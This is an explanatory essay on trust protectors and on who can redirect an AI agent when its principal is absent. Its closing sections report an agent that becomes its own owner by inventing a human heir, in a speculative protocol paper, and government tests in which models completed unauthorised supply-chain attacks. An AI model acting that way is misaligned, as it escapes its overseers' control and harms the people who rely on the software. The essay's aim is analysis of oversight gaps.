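In Maya's case, the trustee should start by sending Helen its reasons and figures, so that she does not have to refuse for lack of information. Helen should then explain her concern about the youngest descendants. The trustee might reply with a forecast showing that the fund can afford the fees, or reduce its proposal to $65,000 a year. Helen can accept either response, but she should not announce at the outset that she will approve only $65,000. Briggs and Richards stress that both sides have a duty to look for common ground.

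If they fail to agree, a court's powers depend largely on why Helen refused. Birt had no doubt that a trustee could ask a court to overturn an irrational or legally flawed veto. Helen's veto would be flawed if she refused because Maya's father had insulted Helen. In *Klug v Klug*, an English case from 1918, a mother who was one of two trustees refused to help her daughter pay a tax bill because the daughter had married without her consent. The court ordered the payment. The mother was a trustee rather than a protector, but a grudge would be no better a reason for Helen to refuse.

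An honest and reasonable refusal is much harder to override. Courts have sometimes insisted on a person's consent even when nobody could ask for it. In *Re Forster's Settlement* (1942), trustees wanted to advance money to three children but needed the consent of their late father's first wife. She had moved to Austria, and nobody had heard from her for a considerable time. The judge could not presume that she was dead and would not dispense with her consent, because the settlors had chosen to require it. A court today could distinguish the case because she was a beneficiary, not a fiduciary protector. Gloster notes that the Isle of Man's appeal court, in *Rawcliffe v Steele*, thought that a court could give a protector's consent itself in an extreme case.

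The trustee could try several other routes, though none is certain to work:

- It could ask the court to send both sides back for more discussion or direct Helen's decision, as a court can when co-trustees are deadlocked. The trustee in *Summit Services* suggested this, and Binnington saw "some merit" in its approach but did not rule on it. Birt also left open whether a court could break a deadlock that was doing real damage.
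- It could rely on a statute that lets a court authorise something "expedient" for the trust. The barrister for B's branch argued that Bermuda's statute covers payments to beneficiaries as well as administrative transactions. The English one covers only administration, so it might help with a share sale but not with Maya's fees. Gloster declined to decide whether either could override a protector.
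- It could surrender its discretion, which means asking the court to make the trustee's decision for it. Macfarlanes doubts that this would bind a protector who had not surrendered hers.

A court could also remove Helen, as the Jersey court removed the protector in the *K Trust* case. Collas Crill's *Trusts* (2026) reports that Guernsey's Royal Court removed two protectors of the Billevese Trust in August 2025 at the sole beneficiary's request. But a reasonable disagreement with the trustee should not be enough for removal.

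Many protectors can also end a disagreement by removing the trustee. The protectors in the 2026 case could remove the trustee only in an emergency. Macfarlanes cautions against using a removal power to pressure a trustee into agreement. A protector can still have good reasons to replace a trustee, and can ask a court to approve the change. According to Mishcon de Reya's *A blessing and a curse* (2026), a Guernsey court this year approved a protector's decision to replace a trustee with one based in the United Kingdom.

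A protector might also ask a court to bless a veto. Writing only four months after the judgment, the law firm Mishcon de Reya predicted that such applications would remain rare, because few vetoes are momentous enough and the trustee might oppose the application to defend its own decision. The firm expected protectors more often to consent to a major transaction on condition that the trustee obtains the court's blessing for it. Blessing a veto might not end the deadlock, because a judge could find both the trustee's proposal and the protector's refusal reasonable.

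### Writing a tie-breaker into the trust

The documents in the 2026 case provided for a vacancy and for disagreement between joint protectors, but not for disagreement between a protector and the trustee. The parties spent more than five years in court just to learn what role the protectors had. Ruth could avoid this by naming an outsider, such as a retired trust lawyer, to decide any dispute that Helen and the trustee could not settle within 30 days. If the outsider charged $5,000, that would be 2.5% of the $200,000 in dispute over Maya's fees.

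Ruth would have to specify what the outsider should decide. If the test is whether the trustee's proposal is reasonable, the trustee will usually win, which brings back the Narrow Role. If the test is whether Helen's refusal is reasonable, Helen will usually win. When both are reasonable, the outsider can settle the dispute only by judging the merits. Ruth should also state whether the outsider must choose one side's figure or may set another. Requiring a choice between the two figures gives Helen and the trustee less reason to take extreme positions.

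The clause also needs a rule for deadlines. Ruth could let the trustee pay the first term's fees while the outsider considers the rest. She could also treat Helen's silence as consent after 21 days, which would prevent the problem in *Re Forster's Settlement*. But the notice would have to reach Helen or someone acting for her. Otherwise, the trustee could use her silence to make a payment while she was in hospital.

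Some settlors will want the protector's refusal to be final because they trust the protector more than the trustee or any outsider. They can write that into the document too, preferably after considering how a refusal the day before a deadline could hurt the family.

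## Does the protector serve the dead settlor or the living beneficiaries?

A protector with fiduciary powers works for the living beneficiaries. The settlor's terms still bind everyone, because they determine who the beneficiaries are and what the protector can do for them. The settlor's other wishes are only a guide. Some American practitioners instead see the protector as standing in for the dead settlor.

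Whether the protector serves the settlor or the beneficiaries usually makes no difference to the decision, since most settlors want their families to do well. It matters when the settlor had firm views that no longer suit the family and the protector still wants to enforce them.

### The settlor's stand-in

On this account, the protector is, in Ruce's phrase, a "living embodiment" of the settlor. Krooks also quotes a milder definition, under which the protector makes decisions that the settlor cannot make, usually because the settlor is dead. Densen, writing for Colorado lawyers in 2012, quotes a similar definition of the protector as a person the settlor appoints to ensure that the trustee carries out the settlor's wishes.

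According to Krooks, a protector with a non-fiduciary power owes a duty only to the settlor, while one with a fiduciary power must follow the settlor's intent and also act in the beneficiaries' best interests. This gives a fiduciary protector little guidance when the two conflict. One of his sample clauses is more useful because it tells the protector to help achieve the objectives shown in the rest of the settlor's estate plan. A beneficiary can check written objectives much more easily than a protector's claim to embody the settlor.

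### The protector who guarded the settlors' wishes

The Royal Court of Jersey rejected the view that a protector stands in for the settlor in September 2012, in *In the Matter of the A and B Trusts*. It heard the case in private and later released extracts from its judgment because so few reported cases dealt with protectors. The extracts leave out most of the family's history.

S, as the court called him, was the protector of two discretionary trusts whose settlors had died. Some beneficiaries asked the court to remove him, and most of the other adult beneficiaries also wanted him removed. According to Mondaq's *Removal of a trust protector*, the applicants complained that S thought his job was to guard the dead settlors' wishes and was therefore indifferent or hostile to the applicants. They also alleged that he had repeatedly failed to supervise the trustee properly.

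S refused to retire and insisted that he felt no hostility. According to the headnote in Law Journals, his vigorous attack on the beneficiaries during the case was inconsistent with this. Mondaq's *The removal of a protector from a trust* (2013) adds that the trial revealed significant tensions between S and the trust company's staff.

The court found that S saw himself as the "living guardian and enforcer" of the settlors' wishes, and it called this view misconceived. It held that his paramount duty was to the beneficiaries from the moment he accepted the office. WealthBriefing reports that the court was particularly concerned that he insisted that the trustees follow the settlors' wishes as he understood them, whatever most of the beneficiaries wanted or needed.

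Ogier's *Removal of Protectors* (2013), a note from the trustee's law firm, is a little fairer to S. It points out that in the evidence the court quoted, S never claimed that his only role was to guard the settlors' wishes. He also expressly accepted a duty to safeguard the beneficiaries' interests.

The court still criticised him for taking too active a part in managing the trusts, and for failing to recognise that this could put them at risk. Yet he had let the trustee leave the proceeds of a large investment portfolio with a bank in its own group. A protector can both interfere too much and supervise too little, because someone looking for departures from the settlors' plan may not notice an ordinary danger to the money.

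The court suspended S's powers immediately and then removed him, although it accepted that he had acted in good faith throughout. It applied the test from *Letterstedt v Broers*, an 1884 Privy Council decision, under which a trustee can be removed if keeping him in office would be "detrimental to the execution of the trusts", with the beneficiaries' welfare as the main guide.

A quarrel is not enough by itself to justify removing a protector, or beneficiaries could get rid of a strict one by starting a quarrel. Collas Crill's *Protectors removal guidance from the Jersey courts* explains that the hostility must come from the way the trust has been run. S had caused much of the breakdown, and the court expected the breakdown to continue.

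### The weight of a letter of wishes

The court compared S's position with the settlors' own. Once a settlor has created a trust, he cannot insist that the trustee carry out wishes outside its terms. The trustee must give a letter of wishes "due regard" but need not follow it. The court saw no reason for a protector with limited powers to have more authority over those wishes than the settlor had. At most, the protector should do his best to see that the trustee considers them.

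Suppose Ruth left a letter asking the trustee to favour students of medicine over students of art. If the trustee never reads it, Helen should object. If the trustee reads it, considers Ruth's reasons and decides to pay for an art degree anyway, Helen cannot call that a breach of duty. If the payment needs her consent, she may judge its merits, as the Privy Council held in 2026, and can take Ruth's preference into account. But she has to decide whether the payment is good for the beneficiaries, and Ruth's hatred of modern art is not enough to settle that.

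A settlor can still create a stronger guardian, because the court was describing a protector with "limited powers of the kind conferred in this case". The ruling also concerns the settlor's wishes, not the terms of the trust. If the trustee ignores the $40,000 limit in Ruth's trust document, Helen can insist on it because it is one of those terms.

Trustees often take these letters very seriously. According to a judgment published by Jersey Law, a letter of wishes dated 23 December 1991 was the impetus for dividing a family's trusts. But a settlor's wishes can change. In the *Piedmont* case, the Royal Court of Jersey describes a first letter under which a daughter's third of the fund was to be held for her children if she had any before 3 September 2004, when she would turn 40. Otherwise, she was to receive it herself at specified ages. A second letter, in February 2006, expressly cancelled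 the first.

A protector who kept following the first letter would have enforced wishes the settlor had withdrawn. A dead settlor cannot write another letter, so the last one stays on file however much the family changes.

### Three standards and one student

A settlor can tell the protector to decide according to original intent, probable wishes or the beneficiaries' best interests. Original intent is what the settlor meant when signing the document. Probable wishes are what the settlor would want today, knowing what has changed. The beneficiaries' best interests are what would do them the most good within the trust's purposes.

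Suppose Ruth's trust document lets the trustee pay only for courses taught on a campus. In a letter signed the same day, she explained that her brother had wasted his savings on a worthless correspondence course. She added that parents should arrange their own childcare. Twenty years after Ruth's death, her granddaughter Tess, who has two small children, wants to become a nurse. She could attend a campus in another city for $40,000 a year or take a recognised degree online for $12,000. Childcare would cost another $15,000. Without it, she would have to study at night and might not finish.

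| Standard | What Helen does | Yearly cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original intent | Leaves the campus rule alone | $40,000 if Tess moves, otherwise nothing | The trust document and the letter |
| Probable wishes | Allows the online degree but not childcare | $12,000 | Ruth's reasons, and people who knew her |
| Best interests | Allows both | $27,000 | Tess's circumstances and the fund's accounts |

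Ruth clearly intended to exclude distance learning, so Tess gets nothing under original intent unless she moves. Helen could describe the intention more broadly, as a wish to avoid worthless courses, but then she would be asking about Ruth's probable wishes. Ruth's complaint was about quality, and she might well have accepted a degree that hospitals recognise. Nothing suggests she would have changed her mind about childcare.

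If Helen asks what is best for the beneficiaries, childcare is worth paying for because it makes Tess much more likely to qualify. The total is also $13,000 a year less than the campus course, which leaves more for the younger descendants. But Helen can only make changes that serve education, so she could not buy Tess a house merely because it would do her more good than a degree.

When the trust document does not specify a standard, the safest one for a fiduciary protector is the beneficiaries' best interests. Helen should still consider Ruth's views, but not treat them as decisive. Zaven Minassian's clause let his protector either benefit the beneficiaries as a group or further Zaven's probable wishes. That choice gives the protector a lot of freedom, because he can use whichever standard supports the answer he prefers.

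### How the evidence decays

Evidence of original intent lasts longest, because most of it is on paper. A protector in fifty years can still read Ruth's document and letter if someone has kept them. An unclear word will be harder to resolve once the lawyer who drafted the document and the people who discussed it with Ruth have died.

Evidence of probable wishes disappears much faster. Helen knew how Ruth argued, what she regretted and when she gave way. But if Helen was 65 when Ruth died, she is 85 when Tess applies, and even she has to guess what Ruth would have thought of an online degree. If the trust lasts a hundred years, Helen's successors will make the decisions for the last eighty, and most of them will never have met Ruth. Ruth's children may remember her well, but as beneficiaries they have a stake in the answer. Eventually, a protector who says Ruth would have wanted something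 will be expressing little more than their own preference.

The protector can collect fresh evidence about the beneficiaries' interests for each decision, so this evidence does not decay in the same way. But there are more people to consider. If Ruth had two children and every descendant also has two, she will have sixteen great-great-grandchildren. A protector who knows Tess's family well is unlikely to know all the others.

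Ruth could therefore let Helen consider what Ruth would probably have wanted, but tell later protectors to rely on the written purposes and the beneficiaries' interests. She should also write down the reasons for her instructions, because a later protector can apply "no worthless courses" much more easily than "no correspondence courses" to a kind of teaching that Ruth never imagined.

### Protectors who obey a living settlor

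A living settlor can tell the protector what to do. In *SEC v. Wyly*, protectors passed the Wyly family's instructions to the trustees for years. Between 1992 and 1996, the brothers Sam and Charles Wyly created a group of trusts in the Isle of Man. They transferred to the trusts stock options from companies on whose boards they sat, and publicly disclaimed beneficial ownership of the securities.

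The protectors were the Wyly family's lawyer, the chief financial officer of the family office and the chief financial officer of another Wyly business. They relayed the Wyly brothers' investment recommendations to the trustees and had the power to replace the trustees. Scheindlin (2014), in *SEC v. Samuel Wyly, et al*, called the protectors "Wyly agents" and found that the trustees had never declined a recommendation.

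In September 1998, for example, one of the protectors recommended investing $10 million in the Edinburgh Fund. Two days later she told the trustee that Sam Wyly's son-in-law ran the fund and that it had no prospectus. The trustee agreed to go ahead, and the next day the protector asked why the money was taking so long. The trustees also bought art, jewellery and furniture at the family's direction. Sometimes the Wylys bypassed the trustees and gave orders to a broker.

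In May 2014 a jury found that the brothers still had or shared power over the securities and should have disclosed it. Bessemer Trust's *Resurrection of “De Facto Trustee” Concept* explains that Scheindlin then based the amount they had to repay largely on the income tax they had avoided. US tax law has an exception for trusts whose independent trustees decide who benefits, but she held that the brothers' trusts did not qualify. The final judgment, published by the SEC, made Sam Wyly liable for about $198 million, including interest.

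The case concerned securities and tax law, and no beneficiary was suing a protector. The facts were also extreme. Two foreigners had posed as the settlors of some of the trusts, and Scheindlin doubted that one of them had contributed even the one dollar he was supposed to. The Wylys' problem was that neither the protectors nor the trustees seemed to exercise any judgment of their own. Scheindlin did not suggest that a protector may never relay a settlor's views.

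The Jersey court had a similar concern about the two sons who took over from their father as protectors in *Piedmont*. According to National Law Review's *Recent Trust Protector Issues Affecting The Enforcement of Trusts*, the court set aside their appointments partly because they had previously done what their father wanted without regard to their duties as directors of family companies. A settlor should want a protector who understands the family but has also shown that he can refuse its requests.

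### Protectors who drafted the trust or are paid by it

The settlor's lawyer is an obvious candidate for protector. In *Law Firms as Trust Directors*, O'Brien argues for appointing the whole firm, because the settlor is more familiar with it than with a corporate trustee and its younger lawyers can continue the relationship throughout a long trust. O'Brien also acknowledges that the work may make the firm more profitable.

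The profit creates a conflict before the trust begins. The lawyer has to advise the client whether to have a protector, whom to choose, how much to pay and whether to excuse mistakes. If the lawyer recommends his own firm, the firm has an interest in the rest of that advice. The drafter may later have to interpret or amend his own work, as Andersen did in *Minassian*. An independent lawyer could review the protector clause before the settlor signs it, which would cost little compared with decades of fees.

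The settlor should also compare the total cost. O'Brien cites a 2021 Delaware case in which a wealth manager offered to serve as an ordinary trustee for $62,500 a year or as a directed trustee for $10,000, a difference of $52,500. If a law firm charged $60,000 a year to direct the trustee, the family would be $7,500 a year worse off unless the firm made better decisions.

The form of payment can also affect a protector's decisions. If Helen receives 0.25% of Ruth's $10 million fund each year, she earns $25,000. Consenting to a $2 million payment would cut her annual income by $5,000, so she has a reason to refuse. A fixed fee or an hourly rate would remove that incentive, though an hourly rate would reward her for spending more time. Under the Uniform Directed Trust Act, a trust director is entitled to reasonable compensation on the same basis as a trustee, unless the settlor provides otherwise.

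### Who watches the protector?

The 2006 article *Trust Protectors: Who Will Watch the Watchmen?*, by the American law professor Gregory Alexander, appeared in the same volume of the *Cardozo Law Review* as Sterk's article on the agency costs that protectors create. Appointing someone to watch the protector only moves the problem to that person, and each new watcher costs money.

Offshore judges have since held that the court ultimately supervises protectors, and have made its power to remove them fairly easy to use. The Isle of Man court said in 2004 that it would remove a protector only in exceptional circumstances, but the Royal Court of Guernsey refused to follow it in the *K Trust* case. Collas Crill's *In the matter of the K Trust* describes how the protector there began acting like a trustee after the settlor's death, bringing her own advisers to trustee meetings and examining everything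 the trustee did "with a fine-tooth comb". According to a comment on Mondaq, she would not leave unless she received indemnities and all her costs. The comment adds that a protector cannot expect to stay merely because the settlor chose her.

In the 2025 *Billevese* case, the Guernsey court confirmed that it can remove a protector who has done nothing wrong. Walkers' *Removal of a protector* (2025) reports that an irretrievable breakdown in relations that was harming the trust was enough to justify removal.

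A court can act only if someone applies to it. The trustee may be the first to see a problem, but the protector can often dismiss the trustee. Hargun (2021), in *In the matter of FA Trust and FB Trust*, dealt with this difficulty in Bermuda. The protector of two trusts was a New York lawyer who, in a journalists' sting, had explained to a supposed adviser to a West African minister how to hide the source of suspicious money. A New York court publicly censured him in January 2019. He had earlier promised to tell the trustee promptly about any official inquiry into his conduct, but he did not mention this one until the trustee raised it.

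In February 2019 a manager at the trust company telephoned the protector to say that it would ask him to resign. He cut her off and said that he would replace the trustee. On 12 March the Bermuda court suspended his power to do so, and in January 2021 it removed him as protector. Without the suspension, he could have dismissed the trustee that had brought the case before it was heard. The judge, Hargun, held that a court can remove a protector without finding wrongdoing, but found that this one had not been thinking mainly of the beneficiaries when he made his threat.

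The Royal Court of Jersey has gone further, stating that a trustee has a duty to seek a protector's removal in certain very limited circumstances, according to Mondaq's *When must a trustee apply to remove a protector*. The note says it is hard to imagine a more awkward obligation, and suggests that it would arise with an ordinary protector in the Cayman Islands only in very exceptional cases, such as serious misconduct when the beneficiaries are children.

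A settlor could let the beneficiaries remove the protector without going to court. This is quick, but it would be a poor choice for the father whose son gambles, because the son could dismiss anyone who refused him money. Krooks also warns that giving this power to the settlor or a beneficiary may bring trust property into that person's taxable estate. He would instead give beneficiaries the right to ask a court to remove the protector.

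The settlor could also give an independent person only the power to remove the protector and choose a replacement from outside the family. This person would not have to review every decision, so the cost would be small, and the court would still be available if both this person and the protector failed. The settlor should also prevent the protector from amending the removal clause. Otherwise the protector could make himself harder to remove, as Lester Schwartz did in the Wellin trust.

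### Successors and empty offices

If each protector serves for about fifteen years, a hundred-year trust will need seven. Ruth might be able to name two people she trusts, but someone else has to choose the other five. Usually each protector appoints the next, which works well if the first was a good choice, but a bad protector can pass the office to someone with the same loyalties.

The lawyer in the Bermuda case had chosen his wife, who was also his law partner, as his successor, and his counsel asked the court to confirm her. Nobody accused her of misconduct, but Hargun refused because she was closely connected to the lawyer and the beneficiaries wanted a clean break. He appointed a Bermuda lawyer for one trust and, for the other, a lawyer in Rome who had advised the family for some time.

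Even the wife's original appointment had been defective. Her husband's letter of July 2009 was meant to name her as his successor, but under the trust document her written acceptance put her in office immediately. He tried to correct this in 2016. Everyone had continued to treat him as protector, so Hargun rectified the letters and validated past acts where necessary. A letter stating that the appointment would begin only when he died or resigned would have avoided the doubt.

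Densen would give protectors discrete tasks for discrete periods to avoid very long appointments. Ruth could appoint each protector for five years, with a decision required before any renewal. That would make it easier for an ageing friend to step down. But whoever decides on renewal will have considerable influence over the protector, so it should not be the trustee the protector is supposed to supervise.

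If a protector's position is left vacant, the result depends on the trust document and local law. Under the Uniform Directed Trust Act, the rules for filling a trustee's vacancy also apply to a protector's, unless the settlor provides otherwise. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the position goes first to anyone the document designates, then to someone the qualified beneficiaries choose unanimously, and finally to someone a court appoints.

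The Bermuda trusts had a different rule. If there was no protector and no successor had been effectively appointed, the trustee could choose one. If it did not, all the protector's powers passed to the trustee. This keeps the trust running but gives the trustee a reason to leave the office empty. Under the same rule, Ruth's trustee could approve its own proposal to exceed the $40,000 limit, and could rewrite the limit if Helen's power to amend also passed to it.

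Under the opposite rule, the trustee can do nothing that needs consent until a new protector takes office, so a student could lose her place at university. Ruth could suspend the power to amend during a vacancy, let the trustee pay fees up to the existing limit, and require an outsider to appoint a new protector within 60 days.

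## Who can change an AI agent's instructions today when its principal is absent?

Whoever controls the account an AI agent runs on can usually change its instructions, even if the absent principal never chose that person. In a company, this is normally an administrator. If the agent belongs to a private person, a relative who knows the password may be able to change them, and sometimes no one can.

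An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as sending email, editing files or paying bills, without asking about each step. Its principal is the person it acts for and takes instructions from.

Suppose Omar rents out a flat and sets up an AI agent to manage it. The agent answers the tenant's email, pays repair invoices up to $500 and asks Omar about anything bigger. Omar then has a stroke and can no longer communicate. A plumber starts sending a $450 invoice every week for work he hasn't done, and the agent pays each one. In winter the boiler fails and needs a $2,000 repair. The agent asks Omar for approval and gets no answer. His sister Nadia wants to stop the payments to the plumber and get the boiler fixed.

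### How the agent keeps working

Omar's instructions are text stored in his account. On a schedule, or when an email arrives, the agent's software gives the model that text and any new email, and carries out the action the model chooses. The software gets into Omar's mailbox and bank with access tokens, digital keys he issued when he connected those services. Some tokens expire, but the software can often renew them without him. All of these steps can happen while Omar is ill or after he dies.

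Products like this are already on sale. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes an agent that acts across a user's apps and files and schedules its own tasks. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work for autonomous workplace tasks* adds that scheduled tasks keep running while the user is away.

Payments may stop sooner, depending on how the principal approves them. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, according to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items and total, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. An agent that could pay only this way would stop spending as soon as its principal could no longer approve purchases.

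Other systems let the principal approve in advance. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. The signature shows that the user agreed, but not that they can still change their mind. An agent with a saved card or a bank login may face even fewer checks.

In many cases the agent probably stops because the payments for it stop. The bank learns of the death and freezes the account, or the card expires, and the subscription lapses. This could take a few weeks, or much longer if Omar paid for a year in advance. The agent then stops without anyone considering whether the tenant needs an answer that week.

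The agent's behaviour can also change while its instructions stay the same. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). If Omar had written "deal with urgent repairs quickly", the new model might interpret "urgent" more broadly than the old one did. Omar could have noticed the difference and reworded the instruction, but nobody is checking now that he is absent. A trust has a similar problem when a new trustee has to interpret a vague clause.

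### Who can reach the controls

| Person or organisation | What they can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | Change or cancel anything in his account | He cannot act |
| An organisation's administrator | Restrict the agent's tools and access, or remove it | A private account usually has no administrator |
| The AI provider | Suspend the account, replace the model or impose rules above the user's | It may not know that Omar is absent |
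| Someone with Omar's password | Almost everything Omar could do | They may have no right to do it, and a security code may go to Omar's phone |
| The bank or email service | Cut off the agent's access | It cannot change the instructions |

Organisations are in the best position to change an agent's instructions when its principal is absent. According to OpenAI, administrators of ChatGPT's business and university accounts can control which connected tools and actions each group may use, and who may use, build or share agents. Since November they have also been able to change the email address on some users' accounts, if the organisation has verified both the old and new email domains. OpenAI sends a notice to the old address. It presents the feature as a way to keep addresses up to date, but it could presumably also help a company recover the account of an employee who has died.

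Stopping an agent fully takes more than ending its current session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends the session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the agent's identity and everything it entitles the agent to. After revocation alone, an agent may still have its registration and its trusted connections to other services. The paper recommends that companies treat an agent like a departing employee by deleting its central identity, removing it from every access list, and transferring or shutting down whatever it owns.

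Omar's agent has no central identity that Nadia can delete. Even if she gets his AI subscription cancelled, the tokens for his mailbox and bank may remain valid, and she would have to find each connected service herself. A record of the agent would help. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an organisation record an agent's owner, purpose, permitted tools and approval thresholds before issuing any credentials. It also proposes requiring fresh approval whenever the agent gains a tool, because an agent approved to read a calendar might later be able to make payments. A private person could keep the same information on one sheet of paper next to their will.

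The provider has more technical power than anyone else on the list, but it is a poor substitute for an administrator. It can shut down an account or change the rules for all its customers at once. To change Omar's repair limit, it would have to decide whether Nadia was telling the truth and what Omar would have wanted, and it has little reason to do either.

Some agents may have no one who can change their instructions. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) discusses agents that run on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by thousands of independent computers. Such an agent can have its own wallet and pay for its own computing. If it keeps its keys inside secure hardware, even the person who launched it cannot extract them. It freezes when its money runs out, but anyone can revive it years later by adding funds. One such system, Spore.fun, launched in 2024. Its agents issue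 their own tokens and create successor agents.

The paper is a work of speculative design and describes an imagined future after the owners die, but the hardware and the wallets exist. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) also considers an owner who dies while the agent keeps operating, and treats such cases as a reason to give the AI a default legal status of its own. Legal status would be a roundabout solution for Omar's agent, since Nadia can easily find the provider and the bank. The argument is stronger for an agent on a blockchain, where a court may find nobody it can order to stop the agent.

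### Whose instructions the developers tell their models to follow

Even someone who reaches the controls has to give instructions that the model will accept. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models' behaviour, ranks instructions by their source. The order is:

1. root rules in the *Model Spec* itself, which nobody can override in a conversation
2. system rules and messages from OpenAI
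3. instructions from the developer who built the application
4. instructions from the user
5. guidelines, which context alone can override.

When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. OpenAI's text of this rule dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI updated the text in December 2025 and August 2026. In its summaries of those updates, OpenAI mentions teenagers, false premises and the limits of the models' abilities, but no change to this order.

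The order has no level for an executor, a guardian or any other successor. A message, whoever typed it, has a user's authority because it arrives in the user's part of the conversation. If Nadia or a thief logs in with Omar's password and writes "stop paying the plumber", that message replaces Omar's instruction.

Suppose she instead emails the agent from her own address and attaches a court order putting her in charge of Omar's affairs. Under the *Model Spec*, text that a model reads through a tool, such as a mailbox, has no authority unless a valid instruction delegates authority to it. This protects Omar from strangers who might email his agent and ask for money, but it also means the model would treat the court order as information, not as an instruction. The model could still consider it, because OpenAI wants its models to consider what the user intended and to avoid irreversible costs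 when they are unsure. It might reasonably pause the plumber's payments, but it would have much less basis for approving the boiler repair.

Another rule makes Nadia's position stranger. OpenAI requires an agent to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers what it may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. In OpenAI's example, an assistant booking a business trip to London proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. The model must stay within the scope unless "the original user or developer" approves a change, even if leaving it would be better for the user.

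Nadia is neither the original user nor the developer. Under a literal reading of the rule, she has a better chance of changing the repair limit if she pretends to be Omar than if she says who she is. The property application's developer could approve the change for her, but only if it is willing to get involved.

The *Model Spec* comes closest to dealing with an absent principal in its rule on timers. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops acting until it gets confirmation of a new scope. Without a timer, the plumber could collect $23,400 in a year. With a 28-day timer that started just before his first invoice, he would get four payments, or $1,800. But the agent would also stop answering the tenant, and the boiler would still be broken. A timer ends the agent's authority but does not give anyone else the power to renew it on better terms.

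A timer brings the software closer to the law on human agents, whose authority generally ends when the principal dies. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal principle that control of an agent presupposes that the principal can keep assessing the agent's work, give new instructions and revoke its authority. Omar can no longer do any of these. But a timer works only if someone has built it into the product, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*.

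Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a constitution describing how it wants them to behave. *Claude's new constitution* lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Successors are not on this list either. The operator who built Omar's property application could decide to recognise them, for example by letting each customer name a second person who may change the settings. That seems more promising than expecting the model to judge a family's legal documents. *Claude's Constitution* also says that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

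### What account-succession tools give a successor

Large technology companies let customers plan for death, but their tools mainly pass on data. Google's Inactive Account Manager lets a user choose people to receive selected data after the account has been inactive for a set period, and the user can also have Google delete the account. The people Omar chooses can download the data he shared with them, but they do not take over his account. If an agent uses Omar's Gmail every day, however, the account might not look inactive.

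Apple's Legacy Contact lets a chosen person request access to a dead user's photos, messages, notes, files and backups. That person needs an access key and a death certificate, so the tool would not help Nadia while Omar is alive but incapacitated. It also excludes saved passwords and payment details, which she would need to get into the other services his agent uses.

Most US states have enacted the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which the Uniform Law Commission approved in 2015. It covers executors, trustees, court-appointed conservators and people acting under a power of attorney. A direction the user gave through a company's own tool takes priority over the user's will, trust or power of attorney, which in turn takes priority over the company's terms of service. The company can choose to give the fiduciary full access, partial access or a copy of the records.

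The Act defines a digital asset as an electronic record in which a person has a right or interest. Omar's stored instructions would probably qualify, so Nadia could ask for a copy if she held one of these positions. She could also ask the company to close his account. But the Act forbids a fiduciary from using this authority to impersonate the user, which Nadia would risk doing if she logged in as Omar and typed new instructions.

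Access to data and authority to redirect an agent are therefore separate. Nadia can use the data to discover that the agent has been paying for imaginary repairs, but to correct the instruction she needs the provider to accept her as someone entitled to give orders, and neither company built its tool for that.

Her safest course is probably to replace the agent. If she has legal authority over Omar's property, she can ask for a copy of his instructions, close his account, cancel the tokens, and set up an agent in her own name with a better repair limit. The new agent would act for her, and she would be responsible for its payments. This should work for a single flat, but it would work much less well for an agent with years of correspondence and dozens of connections, or for a principal who wanted the instructions to remain in force and did not trust the relatives to rewrite them.

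### Proposals for proving an agent's authority

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that a website or another agent should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the necessary permissions. The user would create a digital authorisation for the agent, much as people now authorise an app to read their calendar.

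Such a system could still confirm after Omar's stroke that the agent is an AI agent, that it acts for him, and that he granted the permission. It makes the agent easier to trace to a person, but something else has to show that the person can no longer supervise it.

*Provable Authority* goes further and describes a system that checks authority again each time someone relies on it. An organisation keeps a current record of what its human staff and AI agents may do. Before each transaction, the system looks up the record, checks that its information is recent enough, and compares the amount with limits for that transaction and for the total. It then issues a single-use credential. If Omar worked for a company that used this system, a colleague could record his absence and the next payment should fail. A family would need someone to keep a similar record and would have to agree on who could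 update it.

That last question is hard because a false report of death could be very profitable. Hu and Fangting study the problem using a fictional blockchain standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They wrote the rules, then looked for ways to break them with help from language models. In one attack, someone bribes witnesses to report a living owner dead, and the system itself transfers the owner's agents to the attacker. To prevent this, Hu and Fangting require several independent witnesses, a delay before the transfer, and a period in which the supposedly dead owner can object. In their final scenario, an agent becomes its own owner by inventing a human heir.

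These attacks are hypothetical, so they don't show how often anyone would try them. The delay is still a sensible precaution for ordinary accounts, but a fixed waiting period would do little to help a tenant without heating.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), another speculative design, takes almost the opposite approach. The principal writes a will for the agent, whose instructions can't be changed after the principal dies. The agent then controls the money, with no heir in charge of it. Others can stop the agent only in a way the principal accepted in the will, such as a decision by a group of descendants, a court or a community vote. This protects the principal's wishes from greedy relatives, but it recreates the injured grandson's problem with fixed monthly payments. If one instruction goes wrong, the family must either live with it or end the whole arrangement.

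### Do agents obey when someone narrows their instructions?

Even a person with clear authority to change an agent's instructions depends on the agent to follow the new ones. Recent evidence on whether agents do so is discouraging, although most of it concerns whether they obey limits in general, not whether they follow a successor's instructions.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity tasks before OpenAI released it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often each model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on:

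| Model | Share of test runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, in a smaller set of tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
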